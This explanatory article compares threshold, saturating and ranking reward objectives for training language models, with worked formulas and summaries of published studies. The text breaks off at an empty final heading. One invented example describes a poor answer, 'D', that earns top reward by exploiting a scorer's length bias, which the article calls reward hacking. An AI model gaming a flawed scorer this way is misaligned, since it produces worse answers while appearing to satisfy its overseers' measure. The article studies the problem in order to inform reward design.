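# Threshold and ranking objectives in reward modelling for AI outputs

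## What does it mean to reward the acceptable or the best?

In reward modelling, developers turn judgements about a language model's outputs into a number, the reward, and train the model to obtain more of it. The judgements may come from people, other AI models or automatic checks. Developers have to choose between a reward that records whether an output is good enough and one that records how outputs compare, so that a better output always earns more.

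Suppose a model has written four answers to the prompt "Why does the Moon have phases?", and two teachers grade them. The first reads each answer by itself and decides whether it is good enough. She passes two, which are correct and clear, and fails the others. The second compares all four and looks for the best. He likes the same two answers but has to rank one first, and he picks the one that explains the phases with a lamp and a ball. The difference hardly matters for a pupil, but it may matter a great deal for a model, because training repeats the grading many thousands of times. A model graded pass or fail gets no extra reward for polishing an answer that already passes, whereas a model graded by ranking can always get more, including by giving the grader whatever he happens to overrate.

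A *threshold objective* gives outputs a tick or a cross, depending only on whether they reach a *cutoff*, the score or standard that makes an output acceptable. A *ranking objective* always gives a higher-scored output more reward than a lower-scored one, however good the lower one is. A *saturating reward* lies between the two, rising with quality but levelling off towards a ceiling. The question is how each affects the trained model, given that no grader is perfect.

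The distinction is much older than language models. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, replaced the finely graded pay-offs of economic theory with a function that takes only the values 1 and 0, for satisfactory and unsatisfactory. His example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Simon raises the objection that $16,000 and $25,000 would both satisfy the seller, yet any rational seller prefers the larger sum. His replies include that offers may arrive one at a time, so that the seller must take or refuse each before seeing the next, and that the 1-or-0 function can approximate a utility that rises quickly and then flattens. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon described the procedure again, which he had named satisficing in the 1950s. The chooser forms an aspiration level,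 searches, and takes the first option that meets it. With experience, the level rises where good options are plentiful and falls where they are scarce. Simon's reason for satisficing was that search and calculation take time and effort. Developers of language models have a further reason, because a higher score for an answer may not mean a better answer, whereas a higher offer for a house is worth more to the seller.

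### How training uses a reward

Reward models came to prominence through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique used to train the first release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2026) describes the basic pipeline in three steps in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect judgements on outputs and use them to train a *reward model*, usually another language model with a small extra layer, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the instruction-following model, now called the *policy*, writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. The score usually applies to the whole answer rather than to individual words.

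OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe was the standard for some time. According to Lambert, it used about 10,000 examples for the instruction stage, comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Current recipes are longer and run through many rounds, and RLHF is one of several components.

The reward model only stands in for the judges, and it will be wrong somewhere. Developers therefore seldom let the policy chase the score without restraint. They add a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of the *reference model*, which is the model as it stood before this training. In words, the policy should maximise its expected reward minus β times its divergence from the reference model. In symbols, for a prompt x and an output y:

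J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, r is the reward, and E is the average over the policy's outputs. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over those same outputs y. It is zero when the policy and the reference model agree, and it grows as the policy favours outputs the reference model rarely produces. A policy that always gives an answer the reference model gives one time in a hundred has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6. If the reference model gives that answer one time in a million, the divergence is about 13.8.

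The weight β determines how strongly divergence is penalised. With β at 0.1, the one-in-a-million habit reduces the policy's objective by about 1.4 points of reward, so the habit is worth adopting only if the answer scores that much more than the alternatives. Because β converts divergence into reward, its size is meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores. A score from 0 to 10 with β = 1 has exactly the same optimum as that score divided by ten with β = 0.1. An experiment that compares the two shapes of reward by swapping a wide-ranging score for a 0-or-1 reward, without adjusting β, therefore also changes the strength of the penalty relative to the reward.

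*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) traces this objective to optimal control theory and dates its adoption for language models to 2019. It also notes that some recent work drops the penalty, on the argument that it is needlessly conservative for models that reason at length. Without the penalty (β = 0), the objective no longer depends on the reference model.

In mathematics and programming, rewards can often come from software, called a *verifier*, instead of a model of somebody's judgement. The verifier checks an output directly, by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running tests on the code. In its simplest form, a *verifier reward* is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Dymetman points out that the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1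 optimises the objective above, with r limited to those two values. RLVR is thus the most widely used threshold objective. It is slightly unusual in that nobody had to choose a cutoff on a scale of quality, since the scale has only two values. An elegant proof and a clumsy one therefore get the same reward if both are correct.

A developer can also use a scorer without changing the policy. In *best-of-n*, the developer draws n outputs for the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. A related technique, rejection sampling, also fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring outputs. Best-of-n is pure ranking. Its threshold counterpart would be to draw outputs one at a time and stop at the first that passes, as Simon's seller does with offers for the house.

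### Where the choice arises

The choice between rewarding acceptable outputs and rewarding the best ones comes up in three places: what the judge is asked, the loss used to train the reward model, and how the model's score becomes a training signal.

In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert separates ratings, which score one answer in isolation, from rankings, which compare answers. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in many products collect the crudest rating, a single bit. An eight-point comparison scale for Anthropic's early Claude models had no neutral middle, so the judge had to favour one answer, while the public evaluation site Chatbot Arena let people declare a tie. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings, reduced to a chosen and a rejected answer, and keeps any ratings separately. With this format, a judge who finds both answers useless still has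 to choose one, and the record looks the same as if both had been excellent.

The **loss** is the quantity that the reward model's training minimises. For comparisons, the usual loss is based on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one answer is preferred to another depends on the difference between their scores. For pass-or-fail labels, the reward model can be an ordinary classifier, which learns from each labelled answer separately and returns a probability that the answer is correct.

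Developers can train a policy on the raw score or transform the score first. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) transforms it in a task where a model has to infer a preference, represented as a list of numbers. The raw score is the cosine similarity between the model's guess and the true preference, but the researchers gave a reward of 1 when the similarity exceeded 0.88 and 0 otherwise. They report that with a cutoff below 0.80, almost every guess earned the reward and good ones no longer stood out, while with a cutoff above 0.95, the reward came too rarely for the model to learn from it. Under ordinary training, the result on the task was 42.00 with the cutoff at 0.88 and 4.33 with the cutoff at 0.95. However, success was also measured by whether the similarity passed a cutoff, so a stricter cutoff in that measure may explain part of the drop.

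A developer can aim for "acceptable" at one stage of reward modelling and "best" at another. A reward model fitted to rankings returns a score, and the developer can give the policy a reward of 1 for scores above a threshold and 0 for scores below it. Conversely, a classifier trained on pass-or-fail labels returns a probability, and Lambert lists reranking among its uses. An answer with a 95 per cent chance of being correct then ranks above one with an 80 per cent chance, though both would pass. He also describes reward models trained on pairs in which the chosen answer is a correct solution and the rejected one is an incorrect solution to the same problem, so the judgement is pass-or-fail but the loss is pairwise. A laboratory that "uses preference data" may therefore be training its policy on either objective. The policy receives only the final number, and the reliability of that number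 depends on the question the judge was asked and the loss used to train the reward model.

A graded reward with known bounds can also be treated as a pass-or-fail reward. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) rescales any reward r with a known minimum a and maximum b to s = (r − a)/(b − a), which lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as the probability that an answer is accepted. An answer that scores 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 then has a 70% chance of being accepted. Averaged over the policy's outputs, this chance equals the average rescaled score, so a policy that maximises the graded reward also maximises its *pass rate*, the share of its outputs that count as acceptable, when acceptance is random in this way.

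If a reward is read as the chance that an output is accepted, the shapes differ in how that chance depends on the score. It rises in a straight line for a plain graded reward, jumps from 0 to 1 at the cutoff for a threshold objective, and rises and then flattens for a saturating reward. This reading requires scores with a minimum and a maximum. The usual reward model for comparisons produces unbounded scores, so a developer who wants to treat them as probabilities has to clip or squash them first, which already moves somewhat away from pure ranking.

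### Four answers and a flawed scorer

The four answers about the Moon can now have numbers. The numbers are invented, and the cutoff is 0.8.

| Output | Probability under the reference model | Score from the reward model | True quality |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1.0 | good |
| B | 0.30 | 0.9 | good |
| C | 0.28 | 0.2 | poor |
| D | 0.02 | 1.5 | poor, but exploits a flaw in the scorer |

Output A is the correct explanation with the lamp and the ball, and B is correct but shorter. C blames the Earth's shadow, which is a common mistake, and the reward model gives it a lower score. D makes the same mistake at great length, under tidy headings, and this reward model overrates length. This flaw is realistic, since Lambert lists length bias among the known problems of RLHF. Both teachers would have put D near the bottom. In a real training run, nobody has the last column for every output,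 which is why the developers needed a reward model.

D is an example of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward through a flaw in the scorer rather than through quality. Despite the name, this requires no intent. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more probable, including D as readily as A. The broader problem is *over-optimisation*, which is training past the point where a higher score still means a better output.

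With these numbers, D ranks first and also passes the cutoff, so both objectives reward it. The objectives can differ in how much more reward D gets than A and B, and in whether that difference outweighs the KL penalty on an answer that the reference model gives only one time in fifty.

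## What does a reward model learn from rankings, and what from pass-or-fail labels?

A judge who compares two answers about the Moon reports only which one she prefers, yet a reward model has to give each answer a number of its own. Most developers get from the one to the other with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and that analysts have used to rank sports teams. Each answer has a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of the two strengths added together. With each strength written as exp(r), where r is the score, this becomes

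P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ( r(A) − r(B) )

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) equal to one half. In the invented scores for the Moon answers, A leads C by 0.8, so the formula predicts that a judge will choose A over C 69 per cent of the time. A leads B by only 0.1, so the predicted chance of choosing A over B is close to even, at 52 per cent.

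Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which is the same as minimising

loss = −ln σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

If the model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores it one point below, the loss is 1.31. Each comparison raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's, in proportion to the probability the model had assigned to the opposite choice. The scores therefore change a lot when the model had given the actual choice a low probability, and barely change when that probability was high.

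*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions about judges that the formula requires. Every answer has a fixed true value. Each judge adds a personal bias to each answer's value and picks the answer with the higher total. The difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution with the same spread for every pair. A Gaussian distribution would give Thurstone's older model instead. The assumption of equal spread allows votes to be converted into distances, but it can mislead. If 95 per cent of judges prefer the shorter of two excellent answers, the fitted gap is ln 19, or about 2.9. The gap is the same if 95 per cent of judges prefer a right answer to a wrong one. It measures how reliably judges agree on the order, which need not match how much better one answer is.

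### The missing zero

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. The model therefore learns the order of the answers and the gaps between their scores, but no zero point. If we subtract 5 from all four Moon scores, A becomes −4.0, B −4.1, C −4.8 and D −3.5, while the predicted choices and the loss stay the same. But all four answers now fall below the cutoff of 0.8, which A, B and D reached before. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because the two answers in a pair normally respond to the same prompt. A neural network uses the same weights for all prompts, which probably limits how much these constants vary, but the loss doesn't correct them.

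Adding an unknown constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't harm a policy trained on the raw score, because the best policy for that prompt stays the same, even with a KL penalty. But it is a serious defect for a threshold objective. If a developer gives a reward of 1 to every answer whose Bradley–Terry score is above a fixed number, the threshold will be strict on some prompts and lenient on others, and the developer won't know which.

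In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained several reward models at NVIDIA and tested the best one on RewardBench, a set of nearly 3,000 answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. That model's scores ranged from −33.5 to about 2.7, and an answer that scored −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. The researchers concluded that developers can use such scores to pick the best of ten answers to one prompt, but not to discard every answer below a fixed cutoff.

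Comparing answers to different prompts would help in principle, because it would link the prompts' separate offsets and leave only one free constant for the whole model. Sun and colleagues tried this and got better reward models, especially when the two answers to a single prompt were very similar. However, they used existing reward models to label the comparisons, and it is less clear how a person would compare, for example, a good answer about the Moon with a good recipe for soup.

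### What a forced choice teaches

Suppose that answers A and B are equally good. If a hundred judges compare them and split evenly, the best-fitting gap between their scores is zero. But Sun and colleagues point out that an individual answer in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison, whereas each language model in Chatbot Arena had taken part in more than 26,000 on average. A single record of "A over B" gives a loss of 0.69 when the gap is zero, 0.31 when it is 1 and 0.05 when it is 3. Because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, training keeps widening a gap that should be zero.

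Over thousands of such pairs, random choices largely cancel out, but any consistent way of breaking ties remains. The guidelines for *HelpSteer2-Preference* instructed annotators to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. That is a reasonable rule of style, but the loss cannot distinguish it from a difference in quality, and the more consistently annotators follow it, the larger the gap in reward between the two answers becomes. Position may matter too. Annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6 per cent of tasks and the first in 36.5 per cent, although Wang and colleagues note that stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

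The researchers deliberately left out a "both equally good" option to make annotators choose, though some still wrote in their comments that the answers were equal. They dropped from training the 22 per cent of samples in which the averaged judgement on a pair rounded to zero. This removes noise, but it also removes the best evidence in the dataset that two different answers can be equally good. The resulting scores then reward a policy for favouring one of two equally good answers, which may reduce the diversity of its outputs.

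### What a pass-or-fail label teaches

For labels of acceptable and unacceptable, the usual loss is **cross-entropy**. The model gives each answer a score s and reads σ(s) as the probability that the answer passes:

loss = −ln σ(s) for a pass, and −ln(1 − σ(s)) for a fail

With pass-or-fail labels, adding a constant to every score changes the loss. If an answer that passed has a score of 2, its predicted chance of passing is 88 per cent and the loss is 0.13. Subtracting 5 from the score lowers that chance to 5 per cent and raises the loss to 3.05. The labels therefore fix the zero point, and a score of zero means an even chance of passing on every prompt, provided that the judges applied one standard throughout. Some safety models have a built-in zero of this kind.

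How good an answer must be to score above zero depends on the training data. Stricter judges would raise that level, while keeping all the passes but only some of the fails would lower it. For example, discarding half the fails at random doubles the odds of a pass and adds ln 2, about 0.7, to every score, so some weaker answers would score above zero.

Pass-or-fail labels give the scores a zero but lose the order among passing answers. A and B both pass, so each label pushes that answer's score up, and no term in the loss compares the two. Their scores will still differ somewhat, but the difference reflects the classifier's estimate of how likely a judge is to pass each answer. B might well score higher than A because it is short and plain, though the teacher who ranked the answers put A first.

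### Ratings against comparisons

A rating from 0 to 4 seems to give both a level and an order. In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ratings fairly against comparisons by collecting both for the same answers. Annotators rated each answer in a pair for helpfulness and other qualities, then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. After filtering, 7,118 pairs remained. The reward models all started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The regression model was trained to predict the helpfulness rating by minimising squared error, and the others used versions of the Bradley–Terry loss.

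| Training of the reward model | RewardBench score |
|---|---:|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, direction of preference only | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, pairs weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Regression first, then weighted Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |

The best versions of the two approaches performed about equally well, and combining them did better than either alone. The gain seems to come from the extra judgements. When the researchers replaced the real comparisons in the last row with ones computed from the ratings, the score was 92.9, no better than regression alone.

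Differences of a point are somewhat unreliable, because the researchers used RewardBench scores to choose among saved versions of each model. The regression model's main advantage is that its predictions stay roughly between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can set a cutoff on them. RewardBench doesn't measure this advantage, because it tests only whether a model picks the better of two answers.

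### A classifier trained on winners and losers

Sun and colleagues propose a simpler alternative to Bradley–Terry. They split each comparison into its two answers, label the winner 1 and the loser 0, and train an ordinary classifier on the individual answers. The classifier's score before conversion to a probability serves as the reward. They argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order, so any increasing transformation of the true reward is enough.

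The experiments covered more than 12,000 runs with six base models and two datasets, using best-of-n sampling with n at 500. The classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models and lost less performance as the labels got worse, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. The labels came from existing reward models with artificial errors added, and the reward models being tested were small ones trained on fixed text representations, so the result may not carry over to a large reward model trained on human choices.

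This classification loss labels each answer by whether it won its comparison, not by whether it was acceptable, so a score of zero means an even chance of beating the answers it was compared with. The argument from order applies to best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores, but not to training a policy with a KL penalty. That training weighs the gaps between scores against the penalty coefficient β, so a transformation that stretches the gaps changes the trained policy.

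### Training the policy on single labels

Some developers skip the reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), published in 2023, trains the policy on pairs of answers directly. It takes as an implicit reward the logarithm of how much more probable an answer has become than it was under the reference model:

r(y) = ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

This implicit reward cannot be shifted by a constant, because adding the same amount for every answer would multiply all the policy's probabilities by the same factor, and they would no longer add up to 1. The reward therefore has a fixed zero, which marks an answer whose probability has not changed, whatever its quality.

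Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses the same implicit reward with single answers marked desirable or undesirable. The name comes from the psychologists whose prospect theory treats gains and losses differently. In the version written out in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), training maximises

λ_D · σ( k(r − z₀) ) for a desirable answer, and λ_U · σ( k(z₀ − r) ) for an undesirable one

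Here z₀ is a reference point, k sets how quickly the curve bends, and the two weights λ let a developer count bad answers more heavily than good ones. With k and λ_D at 1 and z₀ at 0, a good answer contributes 0.50 when its probability is unchanged, 0.91 when it has become ten times as probable and 0.99 at a hundred times. The curve levels off like a saturating reward, but it does so as the policy moves further from its original probability for the answer, and the quality standard affects the result only through the label.

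*KTO* (2024) reports that training on single labels did as well as DPO or better on the same preference data, with the pairs broken up. Single labels contain less information about order than pairs do, and KTO's developers had expected to need more of them to make up for this. One explanation in the paper is that KTO in effect ignores examples that are hard to fit, many of which are noise or contradictions, such as judges who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Ignoring hard examples can also make KTO underfit when those examples are sound.

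**Binary classifier optimisation** is closer still to ordinary classification. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) gives its loss as −ln σ(r − δ) for a thumbs-up and −ln σ(δ − r) for a thumbs-down, where δ is the reference point. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) showed that training such a classifier also reduces the DPO loss, which helps to explain why single labels work. The method matched DPO and KTO on paired data. It also worked on three datasets of separate good and bad labels, where the good and bad answers came from different distributions. KTO is also related to classification. According to *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), for a simple classifier it amounts to a form of logistic regression that gives less weight to examples the classifier is already confident about.

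The results on pairs split into separate examples are weaker evidence for threshold labels than they appear, because a "desirable" answer in that data is still just the one that won its comparison. A user who gives a thumbs-up after seeing only one answer is making a different judgement, and datasets in which each answer was labelled separately come closer to testing it.

### Acceptable in what respect?

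A thumbs-down does not record whether the answer was wrong, rude or too long. In *RLBFF*, another NVIDIA study, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use a reward model that evaluates an answer against one stated principle at a time. The model receives a prompt, an answer and a principle such as "accuracy of information" or "code readability", and classifies whether the answer satisfies the principle, so the same answer can pass on accuracy and fail on readability.

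The labels came from written feedback by more than 7,000 annotators. A language model extracted the principles and had to cite the passage that supported each one. The researchers discarded the 13.8 per cent of principles that an answer satisfied only partially, because nobody can tell whether "partially" means 25 or 75 per cent. They then kept only principles on which the annotators' feedback agreed, which reduced an initial 1.2 million to around 100,000. When three volunteers checked a sample, their majority verdict matched the extracted label in 88.9 per cent of cases.

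The resulting reward models could outperform Bradley–Terry models trained on matched data. They scored 86.2 per cent on RM-Bench and 81.4 per cent on JudgeBench, where they led the public ranking in September 2025. Yes-or-no labels can therefore support good rankings. It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the yes-or-no format, because the new models were also given a stated principle and trained on unusually clean labels. The filtering also removed most of the borderline cases, where a cutoff is hardest to apply. Both benchmarks test whether a model picks the better of two answers, so they don't measure whether the line between yes and no is in the right place.

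### Two kinds of ordinal model

Two papers from early 2026 divide a scale into ordered levels, and it is easy to take both for threshold methods. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, published in March, work with the strength of a preference. Their model computes the difference between two scores and learns where along that difference "slightly better" ends and "better" begins:

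P(strength is at most level k) = σ( ζ_k − [r(A) − r(B)] )

The thresholds ζ apply to the difference between two answers' scores, so a constant added to both scores still cancels. A pair of excellent answers therefore receives the same label as a pair of useless ones if the score gap is the same, and the thresholds do not determine whether any answer is good enough.

The method has merits as a way of learning rankings. Its best version had the highest average in seven of twelve combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, against three existing ways of using preference strength and two other versions of the same method. The method made 282 errors, compared with 433 for plain Bradley–Terry, and the average margin on wrongly ranked pairs was 0.5 instead of 3.8. Some of the reduction in margin may be due to scale, since training penalises large thresholds.

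In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (February 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues apply the levels to the quality of a single answer. They object to Bradley–Terry scores because it is hard to set a trusted acceptance threshold on them. Their model assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 9 and uses the average rating as the reward. It learns from ordinary comparisons and from labels of bad, normal and good, which tie an answer to ratings 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. On 100 answers that experts had picked as good and 100 they had picked as bad, the version trained with these labels moved the ratings of the good answers towards 7–9 and those of the bad answers towards 1–3.

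At first, when the two answers in a pair had different level labels, training only rewarded the model for placing each answer in the band for its level. Nothing pushed an answer towards the top or bottom of its band, and the model did worst at telling answers of similar quality apart. Changing the loss to restore that push raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.9 points on a group of tests with verifiable answers. The level labels also reduced the model's calibration error, the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy, from 10.6 to 5.2 per cent. However, the 32-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score fell from 91.3 to 88.9, which Chen and colleagues tentatively attribute to noise in the labels, most of which came from an AI model.

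### How reliable are the judgements?

*HelpSteer2-Preference* only partly supports the usual argument for comparisons, which is that people find them easier to make consistently. It measures agreement with Cohen's κ, weighted to penalise large disagreements more heavily, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement at the level of chance. Raw judgements of which answer was better, and by how much, reached only 0.489. Keeping the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropping pairs with a wide spread raised this to 0.843, and also removing near-ties raised it to 0.878. The filtered comparisons had higher agreement than the helpfulness ratings, which reached 0.791, but the filtering favours agreement and the two kinds of judgement used different scales.

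Annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5 per cent of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, so comparisons pick up distinctions that a five-point scale misses. Ratings also record how helpful each answer is, which comparisons leave out.

Another weakness of ratings is that people use the scale differently, so one annotator's 3 is another's 4. *RLBFF* gives this as a reason for yes-or-no questions, since people who would argue over degrees of conciseness may still agree that an answer is concise. A binary label leaves only one boundary to disagree about, but that boundary can still move. If a judge becomes stricter over a month, her passes in the fourth week reflect a higher standard than her passes in the first, and the zero point moves with them. A comparison made in one sitting is largely unaffected, because she applies the stricter standard to both answers. This argument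 is based on how the labels work, not on a measurement of drift. In the nearest experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues shifted labels of preference strength by one level. Accuracy hardly changed even when they shifted every label, because the learned thresholds moved to compensate. A pass-or-fail classifier with a fixed cutoff cannot adjust in this way.

Comparisons become less accurate when answers are similar in quality. In a worked example by Sun and colleagues, a judge labels about 67 per cent of pairs correctly, and 84 per cent when the variance in quality among the answers is ten times as large. Comparisons will therefore become noisier as a policy improves to the point where most of its answers are good. Pass-or-fail labels will also become less informative, since nearly all of them will be passes, but this does less damage than the wrong labels that comparisons produce.

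### Testing reward models on equally good answers

Most benchmarks for reward models have one right answer per question, so they can't show whether a model arbitrarily prefers some right answers over others. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) added a section called Ties to test for this. Ties contains 102 of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts. A typical prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones.

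The score combines two tests. Every correct answer should score above every incorrect one, and the margin between correct and incorrect answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a model gives two correct answers, "red" and "green", scores of 3.0 and 2.6, and an incorrect answer, "brown", 2.5. The scores pass the first test but fail the second, because the correct answers differ by 0.4 while green is only 0.1 above brown. A policy trained on these scores would gain more by switching from green to red than by switching from brown to green. The Moon scores pass both tests if D is left out, with a margin of 0.7 and a spread of 0.1. Including D makes them fail the first test, because D is a poor answer but scores highest.

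In the June 2025 results, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork had the best overall average and scored 81.2 on Ties. The two highest Ties scores among the leading models, 90.6 and 90.1, came from versions of LMUnit, which judges answers against written criteria. This fits the idea that an explicit standard reduces arbitrary preferences, but models with Bradley–Terry training can also score well. Malik and colleagues trained their own models on comparisons, and their 70-billion-parameter model scored 88.3, against 76.4 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The size and quality of the underlying model seem to matter at least as much as the kind of label. General-purpose chat models used as judges scored from 67.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 83.7 for Claude Opus 4, and newer models have since replaced both.

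Ties, a part of RewardBench 2, measures score gaps between answers to the same prompt, so a model can do well on it and still have no zero point that holds across prompts. *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) lists RewardBench 2, including Ties, among its tests, but not every published average includes Ties. *Beyond Rubrics* (June 2026) left it out because it did not fit the study's evaluation method, which uses one chosen answer and three rejected ones per prompt.

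## How does each kind of reward change what a model produces?

The KL penalty lets us calculate which policy a reward favours. For any β above zero and any reward with an upper limit, exactly one distribution over outputs maximises the objective, and it has a short formula. Training moves a real policy only part of the way to that distribution, but the formula shows which outputs a developer favours by choosing a score or a pass mark as the reward.

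### The best policy for a given reward

The reward term and the KL penalty are both averages over the policy's outputs, so the objective can be written as one sum:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Since r(y) equals β times the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ] )

The part in square brackets looks like a probability distribution, except that its values don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z, gives a proper distribution:

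π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

With this definition, the objective becomes

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

Z does not depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when the remaining divergence is zero, which happens when the policy equals π*. To find π*, we multiply each output's probability under the reference model by exp(reward/β), then rescale the results so they sum to 1.

The proof follows Dymetman, who concludes that a KL penalty turns reward maximisation into an attempt to match a target distribution. The idea is a few years older. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) treats RLHF as a special case of distribution matching and compares it to Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and human preferences as the evidence.

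### Odds under a score and under a pass mark

When we compare two outputs, Z cancels:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] · exp( [ r(y₁) − r(y₂) ] / β )

A fixed gap in reward thus multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, which grows exponentially with the gap. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give an example with β at 0.001, which they describe as commonly used. If two outputs start out equally probable and one scores 0.1 higher, the best policy makes it more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other.

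With Bradley–Terry scores, exp(r(A) − r(B)) is the judges' odds of preferring A to B. The best policy multiplies the reference model's odds by the judges' odds raised to the power 1/β. Suppose again that judges prefer the shorter of two excellent answers by 19 to 1. With β at 1, the policy's odds of producing the shorter answer rather than the longer one are 19 times the reference model's. With β at 0.1, they are 19¹⁰, or about six trillion, times the reference model's, so the policy almost always chooses the shorter answer even if the judges' preference is consistent but mild.

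A higher reward can also make up for a low reference probability. Two outputs end up equally probable when the difference between their rewards equals β times the difference between the logarithms of their reference probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a small simulation with one output that had a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one that had a reward of 1.0. The formula predicts that the rarer output becomes the more probable one when β falls below about 0.132, and in the simulation this happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

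Under a 0-or-1 reward, the formula multiplies the reference model's probability for every passing output by the same factor, exp(1/β), and for every failing output by 1. Passing outputs become more likely relative to failing ones, but any two passing outputs keep the odds they had under the reference model, whatever the value of β. This prevents a good answer from losing out to another good answer with a slightly higher score. As GX-Chen and colleagues point out, a correct answer that the reference model rarely gives also stays just as rare relative to common correct answers.

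As β falls towards zero, exp(1/β) grows without limit and the share of failing outputs shrinks to zero. Dymetman proves that the best policy approaches the filtered model, which is the reference model restricted to passing outputs. In the proof, the total variation distance between the two (the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other) equals the share of failing outputs that the best policy still produces. With a graded score, the best policy also approaches a filtered version of the reference model as β falls, but one restricted to the outputs that tie for the highest score, and often there is only one.

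When β is exactly zero, the filtered model is only one of many policies that maximize a 0-or-1 reward. A policy that spreads its probability over all passing outputs and one that always gives the same passing output both get an average reward of 1. Even a tiny penalty breaks this tie, because the filtered model has the smallest divergence from the reference model of all policies that always pass. This describes the optimum, but real training often produces far less variety than the filtered model has.

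The formula also assumes that the penalty is averaged over the policy's outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues note that some implementations may have estimated the divergence in the opposite direction, averaging over the reference model's outputs. The best policy then has a different formula, but outputs with equal rewards still have the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model.

### From β to a pass rate

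For a 0-or-1 reward, there is an exact link between β and the pass rate. Let p₀ be the reference model's pass rate and μ the best policy's. Since training multiplies every passing output by exp(1/β), it multiplies the odds of passing by the same factor:

μ / (1 − μ) = [ p₀ / (1 − p₀) ] · exp(1/β)

The logarithm of the odds is called the logit, so

1/β = logit(μ) − logit(p₀)

In the Moon example, A, B and D pass, so the reference model's pass rate is 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.72, and its odds of passing are 0.72/0.28, or about 2.57. To raise the pass rate to 0.99, which is odds of 99, training has to multiply the odds by 38.5. The natural logarithm of 38.5 is 3.65, so β must be 1/3.65, or about 0.27.

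The same β has different effects on other prompts. A factor of 38.5 raises a pass rate of 10 per cent to 81 per cent, but raises one of 0.1 per cent only to 3.7 per cent. Dymetman points out that reaching a target of 90 per cent requires a β of 0.23 if the reference model passes a tenth of the time, about 0.45 if it passes half the time, and no training at all if it already passes nine times in ten. He therefore argues that developers should choose a target pass rate, estimate the current one from a batch of samples, and use the two to calculate β. No such closed formula exists for a general score, and the average score would in any case mean less to most people than a pass rate.

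### The four answers under both rewards

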